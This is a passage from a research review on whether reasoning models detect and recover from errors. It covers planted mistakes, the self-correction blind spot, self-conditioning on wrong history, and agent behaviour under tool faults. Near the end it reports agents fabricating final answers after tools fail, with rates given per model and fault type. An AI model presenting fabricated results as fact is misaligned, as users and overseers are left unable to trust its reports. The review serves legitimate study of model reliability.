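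The pattern reverses on LogiQA2, where instruct models beat thinking models on both recovery and accuracy. Nyandwi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which often worked on this benchmark. Instruct models skipped steps in 34.2% of their solutions, compared with 20.3% for thinking models.

These recovery rates have a serious flaw. One of the labelled failures is the "lucky guess", a right answer reached through wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Because the answer is right, every lucky guess counts as a recovery, even though the model repaired nothing.

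The published figures allow a rough correction. Nyandwi and colleagues report that solutions without any labelled failure were right 96% to 99% of the time. Taking 98% as typical, about 290 of every 1,000 MATH-500 solutions by thinking models must have contained a failure to produce the reported accuracy and recovery rate. About 118 of those 290 ended in the right answer, but 79 were lucky guesses. Without the lucky guesses, 39 of the remaining 211 solutions recovered, a little under a fifth. The same calculation for four of the benchmarks gives these estimates, again with thinking models first:

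| Benchmark | Reported recovery rate | Estimate without lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 41% / 18% | 19% / 6% |
| MathVista | 46% / 48% | 22% / 7% |
| MMMU | 33% / 34% | 17% / 11% |
| LogiQA2 | 11% / 25% | 3% / 3% |

On these estimates, the reversal on LogiQA2 disappears, and thinking models recover more often on MathVista and MMMU as well, so making fewer errors explains only part of their advantage on those two benchmarks. But recovery is much rarer than reported, and even the lower estimates include solutions that merely skipped a step. On MATH-500, lucky guesses made up 7.9% of thinking models' solutions and 3.6% of instruct models', a difference that accounts for 4.3 of the 7.1 points by which thinking models were more accurate.

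The labels may also be biased. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled failures, so it may have been more likely to miss an error in a right solution than in a wrong one. That would make recovery look rarer than it is. A manual check of 120 solutions found 95.1% agreement with GPT-4o, but it covered the labels for reasoning behaviours, not those for kinds of failure.

Repeated attempts at the same problem provide some evidence that correction helps. Nyandwi and colleagues had the thinking and instruct versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 solve each of 250 maths problems eight times. Across attempts at the same problem, the thinking version was right 27 percentage points more often when it explicitly revised an earlier step than when it revised nothing, while the difference for the instruct version was 8 points. Problem difficulty can't explain these differences, but solutions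 that were already going well may have been easier to correct.

A separate test of Qwen3 thinking models resembles the 50-step example. On MATH-500, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% with a recovery rate of 71.8%, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.4% with a recovery rate of 48.6%. If solutions without a failure were again right 98% of the time, the smaller model would have made errors in about 28% of its solutions and the larger one in about 17%. On that assumption, the smaller model reached similar accuracy with more errors and more recoveries, though lucky guesses count as recoveries here too.

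## Do reasoning models correct errors planted in their own reasoning?

Reasoning models often correct a single error that an experimenter inserts into their reasoning, and more often than most non-reasoning models do. They are much worse at recovering when the inserted text contains an entire line of wrong reasoning. It is uncertain how far either result applies to models' own mistakes, because the few tests on such mistakes found much lower correction rates.

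Most of these experiments involve no tools. The researchers plant the errors themselves, so they know what went wrong and where, whereas Nyandwi and colleagues had to rely on GPT-4o to find the errors in the solutions they collected.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but fails to check. To separate these cases, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues an answer that the experimenter has begun with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In Tsui's example, the model ended its turn without correcting the 3 in its own answer, but when the user proposed 3, it replied that the answer was 2.

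Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's answer) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is 0 if it does equally well whether the error is in the user's message or in its own answer, and 1 if it never recovers from the error in its own answer. It is negative if the model does better when the error is in its own answer. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved 65.2% of a set of grade-school maths problems when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's answer, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

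Tsui used 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder maths solutions in which a language model had made a mistake on its own. Across 14 openly available non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows the models' average accuracy, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's answer.

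| Source of the error | In the user's message | In the model's answer | In the model's answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistakes planted in GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real mistakes in harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Reasoning models had small blind spots, some of them negative. But a model can have a small blind spot and still fail to correct most errors. DeepSeek trained the smaller R1-Distill models to imitate R1's written reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version had a blind spot of only 0.5% on the real mistakes, because it solved about 49% of the problems in both versions.

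### An ability that is present but unused

The word "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% and brought several non-reasoning models close to their reasoning counterparts, even though it contains no information about where the error is or what the right answer is.

| Model | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
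| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% (thinking on) |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% (thinking on) |

If one uninformative word is enough to make the models recover, they must already have been able to solve most of these problems despite the error, but they didn't recheck their reasoning without a prompt. The Qwen3 rows also show that reasoning training doesn't make models recheck in every setting, since the trained 32-billion-parameter model recovered from almost none of the errors with thinking off.

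Tsui attributes the missing habit of self-correction to post-training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in eight public datasets. In each of the five instruction-following datasets, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170, but a smaller reasoning dataset, s1K-1.1, had a median of zero. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two large collections and the instruction-following data, because reasoning texts are much longer and words like "But" and "No" have many other uses.

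A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned to reconsider its answers rather than to do better maths. However, the blind spot is measured relative to the model's accuracy on errors in the user's message, and part of the reduction came from a fall in that accuracy. On the GSM8K errors, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own answer, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. Measured against the original 65.2%, the blind spot would have shrunk from 97% to 44%, instead of to the reported 35%.

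Tsui also looked for the cause inside this model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A network represents each token (a word or part of a word) it processes as a list of numbers. Tsui recorded these numbers at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's answer and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the difference. Subtracting a multiple of this average while Llama processed an error presented as its own raised its accuracy on the GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly shifted the numbers in this direction, so it seems to work differently.

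These results call for caution because every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so doubting an answer never hurts a model's score. In ordinary use, a model that reconsidered every answer would sometimes abandon a right one, as GPT-3.5 did when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its work. Newer models still do this to varying degrees. In *SIRIS* (2026), a test of whether models can tell which simulation errors matter, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its earlier choices on review and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

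The other reason is that the two versions differ in more than who seems to have made the error. When the error is in a user's message, the model starts a fresh reply and can solve the problem from the beginning, but when the error is in its own answer, the model is partway through a turn, possibly at a point where answers normally end. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these effects.

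### When the error moves from a thought to a tool result

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found a similar asymmetry with a different method. The researchers placed a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's recorded reasoning and then asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, the output of a calculator tool or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model named the claim and rejected it.

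Repeating the planted claim under an outside label, such as a memory entry or a user message, raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 40% to 90% when the claim also came from the user.

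Results were mixed for the two reasoning models in the study. gpt-oss-20B already rejected the claim in its own reasoning 76.7% of the time, more often than any other model, and no label produced a statistically significant gain. Qwen3-30B started with a rejection rate of 53.3%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 on these problems. The user and tool labels barely changed that rate, while the memory label raised it by 30 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems, so small differences could be due to chance.

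Chen and colleagues conclude that the label largely explains why models fail to correct the error. But the labelled versions also repeat the claim, which makes it more prominent. In a further test on Qwen2.5-72B, part of the gain came from setting the repeated claim apart with brackets or tags that named no source, and the rest came from the label.

The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false claim. Relabelling therefore mainly makes models acknowledge errors rather than improving their answers. Tsui's measure, by contrast, gives full credit when a model corrects an error without mentioning it. Counting only phrases such as "I made a mistake" would underestimate how often models recover.

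### One slip in a solution the model has begun

Some non-reasoning models correct planted errors without being prompted to check. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered the text, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

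In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and recalculated.

The researchers also had all seven models continue from the same set of openings, which another model had written and which were altered in the same way. The error is planted in both conditions, although the study calls the first one "on-policy". The table shows how often five of the models reached the right answer.

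| Model | GSM8K: no slip | GSM8K: own opening | GSM8K: shared opening | MATH-500: no slip | MATH-500: own opening | MATH-500: shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
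| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 57.8% | 25.4% | 28.0% |

Silver and colleagues' claim that only R1 avoided a meaningful drop is true on MATH-500, where R1 lost less than two points, but not on GSM-Symbolic, a set of modified GSM8K problems. There, R1 fell from 98.4% to 80.0% with its own openings and to 76.8% with the shared ones.

R1 is also by far the largest of the seven, with 671 billion parameters, so its lead could come from scale as well as from reasoning training. QwQ-32B-Preview gives better evidence of the effect of training, since it is less than half the size of the two 70B-class models, Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B. On GSM8K, it recovered much more often than they did when it continued its own openings. On MATH-500, the three were close. After a slip, QwQ kept 72% of the accuracy it had without one, Llama 70% and Qwen 63%. Even this comparison doesn't isolate reasoning training,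 because QwQ and Qwen come from the same developer but differ in size, and Llama comes from another developer.

With the shared openings, QwQ lost its advantage on GSM8K and recovered less often than either of the larger models. The researchers read its solutions and found that its usual self-questioning depended on the style of the text it had to continue. Its reasoning training may have taught it to check its work mainly when the text looks like its own reasoning.

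The results depend a lot on the study's design. Tsui, like Silver and colleagues, planted errors in GSM8K solutions, and both studies tested the same two large non-reasoning models. Qwen 2.5 72B recovered from 58.0% of Tsui's errors and Llama 3.3 70B from 27.5%, but Llama did slightly better than Qwen with Silver and colleagues' openings.

### A whole line of wrong thought

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted much longer passages. They started a reasoning model's thinking with text of one of four kinds and let the model continue:

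- Uninformative thoughts sound like reasoning but contain nothing about the problem.
- Irrelevant thoughts work on a completely different question, for example photosynthesis when the question is about polynomials.
- Misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered version of the question.
- Incorrect thoughts address the right question but end in a wrong answer. The researchers took these from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that often makes mistakes.

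The main tests used five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions from mathematics, science and programming. The researchers first showed the models each thought and asked whether it was helpful. Most models recognised the first three kinds of thought well, and larger models did better. The models were poor at recognising incorrect thoughts, which requires checking the solution or solving the problem again. They were better at solving these questions from scratch than at judging whether another solution was right.

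Being able to recognise a bad thought did not help models much when their own reasoning began with it. All four kinds of bad thought lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, even though the larger models could identify them almost perfectly.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the planted thoughts were irrelevant and short, containing only the first tenth of the original passage. The smallest R1-Distill model had 1.3 times the accuracy of the largest. In two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, larger models either did no better than smaller ones or did worse. The larger models were more likely to continue the planted train of thought.

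Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures from trials that planted short irrelevant thoughts in the 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it finished the irrelevant reasoning but returned to the real question in its response, and in 5 it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, it continued the irrelevant thought.

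In 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but it reconsidered only steps within the irrelevant problem. Anyone measuring self-correction by counting words like "Wait" would have found it in runs where the model never looked back at the question.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points for the other types. Even with this addition, accuracy with incorrect and misdirecting thoughts was at most about half of what the models achieved without a planted thought. An explicit instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points.

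### Disturbing reasoning that has gone well so far

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, criticise this design as unrealistic, because the planted text doesn't build on anything the model has written. They began with correct reasoning by each of nine open reasoning models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, they disturbed the reasoning and discarded the rest. Some changes were misleading, such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of an unrelated train of thought. Others added noise or kept the content and changed only its source or wording.

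Each model continued each altered text eight times, and the researchers counted the model as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Recovering from noise or misleading text could make the reasoning more than 200% longer.

One harmless change, having another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, did lower the reasoning models' accuracy. It also made phrases that express doubt, such as "let me check", rarer. Other changes prompted more doubt, which helped models recover. This fits Tsui's finding that a single "Wait" can set off a correction.

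The near-perfect results are partly due to the choice of problems. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, so that any new failure would come from the disturbance. A model that can easily solve a problem is well able to notice a wrong step in the solution.

They also repeated Tyen and colleagues' test, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a puzzle solution. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found it in 82.7% of logical-deduction solutions, compared with 40.7% for GPT-4, and in 88.7% of bracket puzzles, compared with 17.1%. But another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, scored only 25.0% on logical deduction, lower than GPT-4.

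A closer comparison uses two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to think at length and the other to follow instructions. The thinking version did much better on word sorting (50.8% against 2.8%) and logical deduction (76.8% against 57.2%), but the two were within a point on arithmetic and on tracking shuffled objects. Extended reasoning can therefore help models find errors, but the benefit depends on the task.

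### How the results fit together

R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 91.6% of the problems when Tsui's GSM8K errors were in its own answer, slightly more than when they were in the user's message. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, the same model often followed an irrelevant thought to the end, so the difference in performance must come from the experiments.

One likely reason is the amount of correct material around the error. A wrong overtime rate conflicts with the problem statement and perhaps with nearby steps, so a recheck can expose it. When a model's reasoning starts from a different question, each step may be consistent with the one before, so rechecking the arithmetic will find nothing wrong and the model has to go back to the user's question. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, even the unrelated passages usually came after correct work on the right problem, which the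 model could return to.

This would explain why the three studies from 2025 reached such different conclusions. Silver and colleagues found that models without reasoning training could correct some slips, and Tsui found that the cue "Wait" could get them to correct many more. Reasoning training and thinking mode make models reconsider more often without such a cue. But Yang and colleagues found that models can still miss that they have set out to solve the wrong problem, because many of their checks are local.

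The effect of scale also depends on the error. Larger models recovered more often when von Recum and colleagues altered sound reasoning, but short irrelevant openings distracted them more easily.

### Planted errors and a model's own

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted mistakes like theirs may be easier to correct than a model's own. Tsui tested this on three non-reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using mistakes the models had made and left uncorrected. When the user's message contained these mistakes, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B reached it in 9.9% of cases with its own mistakes from ProcessBench, a collection of faulty maths solutions, compared with 65.2% when the user's message contained a GSM8K mistake planted by GPT-4.1.

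Part of this gap comes from harder problems. Without the two most difficult sources in ProcessBench, Llama's rate rises to 12.4%, still far below 65.2%. Another part comes from selection, because the collection contains only mistakes that the model had already failed to correct. Tsui therefore treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The remaining errors could reflect missing knowledge or another failure to check. The test included no reasoning models, so it cannot show whether they do better.

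Correction rates on models' own errors are also hard to compare, because the errors a stronger model still makes tend to be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 94% of questions correctly and fixed 16.7% of its errors without outside help, while GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. The Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected almost three times as many, presumably because a new attempt can succeed even if the model never finds the mistake.

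The evidence is also limited because most companies that sell access to closed models don't let users write the beginning of a model's answer or edit its hidden reasoning. Yang and colleagues therefore could not test o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tsui could test two Claude models, which had average blind spots of 52.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4% (Claude Sonnet 4). Chen and colleagues tested closed models by asking for an audit in a new message, but this method can't show whether a model would have checked its reasoning without being asked.

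Even with open models, most experiments plant the error in text that the model is still writing, whereas an agent may have to deal with a mistake it made many tool calls earlier. Silver and colleagues suggest making planted errors more realistic by choosing mistakes that the model might well have made. A researcher who runs an open model can see the probability it gives to each possible next token, and could choose a wrong continuation with a high probability.

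## Do earlier mistakes in the record cause later ones?

Models that answer without reasoning make more mistakes when their record already contains some, and this is true of larger models too. Reasoning removed the effect in an experiment on Qwen3, apparently because the models worked out each new answer without relying on their old ones. Working this way keeps earlier errors from causing new ones but doesn't correct them, and it helps less when each step has to build on an earlier result.

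### A running total with planted mistakes

The main evidence for self-conditioning comes from the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, in which the model adds the value of one word per turn. Suppose that "chair" is worth 20, "plant" −7 and "stone" 15:

| Turn | Word | True total | Total in the rewritten record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chair (20) | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | plant (−7) | 13 | 31 |
| 3 | stone (15) | 28 | the model answers here |

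The experimenter has replaced the correct answer in turn 2 with 31, which looks like the model's own answer. If the model adds 15 to 31 in turn 3 and answers 46, the total is wrong, but the model has made no new mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore define turn accuracy as the share of runs in which the model updates the previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. By this definition, 46 counts as correct and 44 counts as an error.

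In the full experiment, the researchers rewrote the record to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is right, the length of the record caused the drop. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the wrong answers must be causing the further drop, because the length stays the same.

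Both longer histories and planted errors made models less accurate. With an error-free history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. But even these three became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained mostly to predict how a text continues, and after a long run of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) find that agents similarly imitate their own earlier responses as if these were examples to follow, and do so more strongly when more of the history is in their context.

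With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

### Why thinking helped

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern. The other is that the model may think through each turn afresh, so its earlier answers influence it less. They read the thinking traces and found that the models did not refer back to those answers.

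Training alone is unlikely to explain the result. The Qwen3 models use the same weights with thinking on or off, yet they self-conditioned with thinking off. If reinforcement learning weakened self-conditioning, it did so mainly for text written in thinking mode. This fits Tsui's finding that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 corrected very few planted errors with thinking off.

Thinking afresh insulates a model from an earlier mistake without correcting it. In the example, correcting the mistake would mean noticing that 31 is wrong and replacing it. A model that instead adds 20, −7 and 15 from the user's messages gets 28 without checking the 31. It could not tell the user that the earlier total was wrong, and if it had already sent that total to someone, that person would still have the wrong figure.

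The scoring rule makes it unclear whether the models did even this. Taken literally, the definition of turn accuracy counts 28 as an error, because 28 is not 15 more than 31. Either the grading also accepted true totals or the models added correctly to the last wrong total, and neither requires a model to have found a mistake.

Qwen3's standard prompt format deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models saw wrong numbers but none of the faulty reasoning that might have produced them. Sinha and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 3 models, prompting them to work step by step and leaving reasoning in the history. They wrote flawed reasoning to match the planted answers, and accuracy again fell as errors accumulated. But Gemma 3 was also trained differently from Qwen3, so this comparison cannot show whether the visible reasoning or the training was responsible.

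*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separates the effect of reasoning at each step from the effect of keeping earlier reasoning in view. Agents had to archive unlocked files while background events locked and unlocked some of them. Each event named the file but not its new state, so the agent had to work out the state from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were on locked files. Reasoning at each step lowered the rate to about 2%, and keeping earlier reasoning in view lowered it by only another half a percentage point. In episodes twice as long, keeping earlier reasoning in view lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

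These results support the second explanation, since the benefit came mainly from fresh reasoning, but that reasoning sometimes failed. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event then locked it. Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of these cases without thinking and in 21 with thinking. In all 21, the file's lock had also changed earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. In a repeat test, numbering the events reduced such errors from 26 to 13.

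### Newer models often keep their old reasoning

Several newer models keep their earlier thinking in the record, so they lack the protection from earlier mistakes that Qwen3's format provided. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes agents that carry all their earlier thinking forward, and reports that this works better than removing it, especially in software engineering and long web searches. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) finds that keeping earlier thinking improves reasoning models' scores by about 2–5% on a test of multi-turn tool use.

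Keeping a model's earlier reasoning in the record can help in some tasks and hurt in others. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of conversation with a goal, such as persuading someone to donate. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the average result in three of them and raised it in the fourth.

These comparisons keep or remove the model's own reasoning, much of which may be sound, so they don't show what happens when the retained reasoning is wrong. Yang and colleagues' results give reason for concern, because the reasoning models they tested often followed planted incorrect reasoning through to its conclusion.

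### When each step builds on the last

In the running-total task, a model can always recompute the total from the words in the user's messages. Many long tasks don't allow this, so a single wrong value can make everything after it wrong, even if the model makes no further mistakes.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows this with a simple counter. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a series of records and began each answer with the number of records so far. With its history unaltered, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's history by 10, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When each message after the change began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The measure used by Sinha and colleagues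 would give the runs without a reminder a perfect score, because it detects new mistakes rather than ones carried forward, and each count was one more than the last.

A reasoning model can carry errors forward too. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. This took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs there, including some abandoned development runs, never produced one. When a run went wrong, the model had typically passed on one of the numbers incorrectly, and the error spread through the later calls. In principle, the model could have started again from the original text, but that would have meant repeating up to 196 calls.

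Removing earlier reasoning from the context may have protected Qwen3, but success collapsed when Pai and Xian did it here. Putting the same words in the model's visible replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 steps. The model therefore seems to need its earlier reasoning in the same place it appeared during training. A format that hides old errors can also remove notes the model needs for a long task.

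*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers weaker evidence that errors cluster within reasoning. It finds a state-tracking error in 8.9% of steps that follow an error and in 3.1% of steps that follow a correct one. Harder problems would produce some of this correlation even if no error caused another.

Tests of newer models in conversation also suggest that thinking doesn't always protect them from their earlier mistakes. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares how models score when the conversation history contains their own replies, GPT-5.5's replies, or only the user's messages. In the part of the benchmark where it reports that models lose track of the current state, 17 models averaged 61.3% with their own replies, 75.4% with GPT-5.5's and 75.1% with only the user's messages. Kimi K2.6, with thinking on, scored 61.3%, 80.5% and 84.1%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also with thinking on, scored 73.5%, 80.5%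 and 73.4%, so replacing its own replies with GPT-5.5's helped, but removing them did not. The experiment did not control how many errors the replies contained, so habits other than repeating mistakes could explain the lower scores with models' own replies.

### Does the effect carry over to agents?

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in an existing collection of failed agent runs from ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools). Annotators had already described what went wrong in the runs, and the researchers searched these descriptions for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed.

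| Benchmark | Failures that resemble self-conditioning |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | about 48% |
| WebShop | about 33% |
| GAIA | about 20% |

These estimates show that the pattern is common among failures, but not that the record caused it. An agent that keeps rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results may be imitating its earlier actions, or it may have no better idea. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the history while keeping the task the same. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step in such tasks was right is often a matter of judgement, so they built an artificial task.

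*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) comes closer to a causal test, using small models. It measures how likely a model is to make each of several possible tool calls before and after the record shows one of them failing. The failed call was never the most likely choice beforehand, but it became the most likely on a large fraction of the test items once its failure was in the record.

An error in an agent's record can also do harm when the agent doesn't repeat it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave out a filter or use a wrong ID early in a task and then treat the result as correct. Their later work can be consistent with the mistake, so they see no contradiction that would prompt them to check.

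### Checking or trimming the record

Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total before each new turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the extra text filled its context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), and its accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 with thinking barely improved. It often failed at the check, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors while recalculating.

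Trimming the record to the most recent turns worked better. Gemma 3 kept going for longer, and shorter windows helped more. Trimming suits the running-total task because each step requires only the last total and the new word. But the model can't correct a total that is already wrong, because the words needed to recalculate it are no longer in the window.

Earlier replies can often be trimmed in ordinary conversations too. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the assistant's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, and the new responses were often at least as good as those written with the full history. In one case, a model that could see its earlier code for one charting method copied an unsuitable setting into the code for another. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed.

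Trimming an agent's record can remove useful evidence of failure. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that the small models in *Feedback That Backfires* repeated a failed call most often when the researchers deleted the failed step and let them retry. A model that chose a call once will probably choose it again if its record hasn't changed.

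Editing the record doesn't undo what the agent has done. In the running-total task, correcting the record corrects the error because the last total exists only there. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this problem with a task in which agents filled in a plan, such as a week of meals, and saved each choice. They stopped 319 runs after an agent had saved a wrong choice, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They measured what share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries, usually three, ended up right.

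| Record given to the model | Entries that ended up right |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Edited to show that the agent had saved the right choice | 43.7% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the error and the right choice | 65.8% |

The models did worse when the record was made to look clean than when the error was left visible. They may have treated the entry as finished and not returned to it, but that doesn't explain most of the loss, which came from other entries. The truthful note helped mainly by supplying an answer, since about three quarters of its gain came from the entry it named. A system that manages an agent's history often wouldn't know that answer.

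Pakhomov and colleagues gave the same two models a second set of tasks in everyday apps, varying both the record and the database. When a change to the database had not taken effect, the models completed 28.5% of tasks if the record listed the change as successful and 45.4% if it listed the change as failed. When the change had taken effect, they completed 48.9% if it was listed as successful and 38.5% if it was listed as failed.

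## Do reasoning training and model size help when tools fail?

Agents that write out their reasoning are less likely to report a wrong answer as fact after a tool fault, but they don't complete more of the faulted tasks. Larger models sometimes complete more tasks under faults, though it is unclear whether size improves recovery itself. Several of the strongest models do much better when their instructions warn them that tools can fail. This means they can detect some faults that they otherwise let pass.

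### Four agents on a real file system

Kaynar and colleagues built RetryRealistic, a test environment in which agents work with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. It has 30 tasks, each with a planned second route to the answer. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. In each faulted run, one of nine kinds of fault affects a chosen tool call. Four agents each attempted every task three times with each kind of fault that applied to it, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the agents, compared each final answer with the known correct answer.

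| Model | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 is the only one of the four models that Kaynar and colleagues describe as a reasoning model. It answered correctly only slightly more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, but it fabricated an answer in about a sixth of the runs it didn't get right, compared with about half for Haiku.

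The kind of fault also made a large difference. This table pools the four agents:

| Fault | Does a retry work? | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | never | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | never | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | never | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
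| Login required | never | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script ends with an error | never | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
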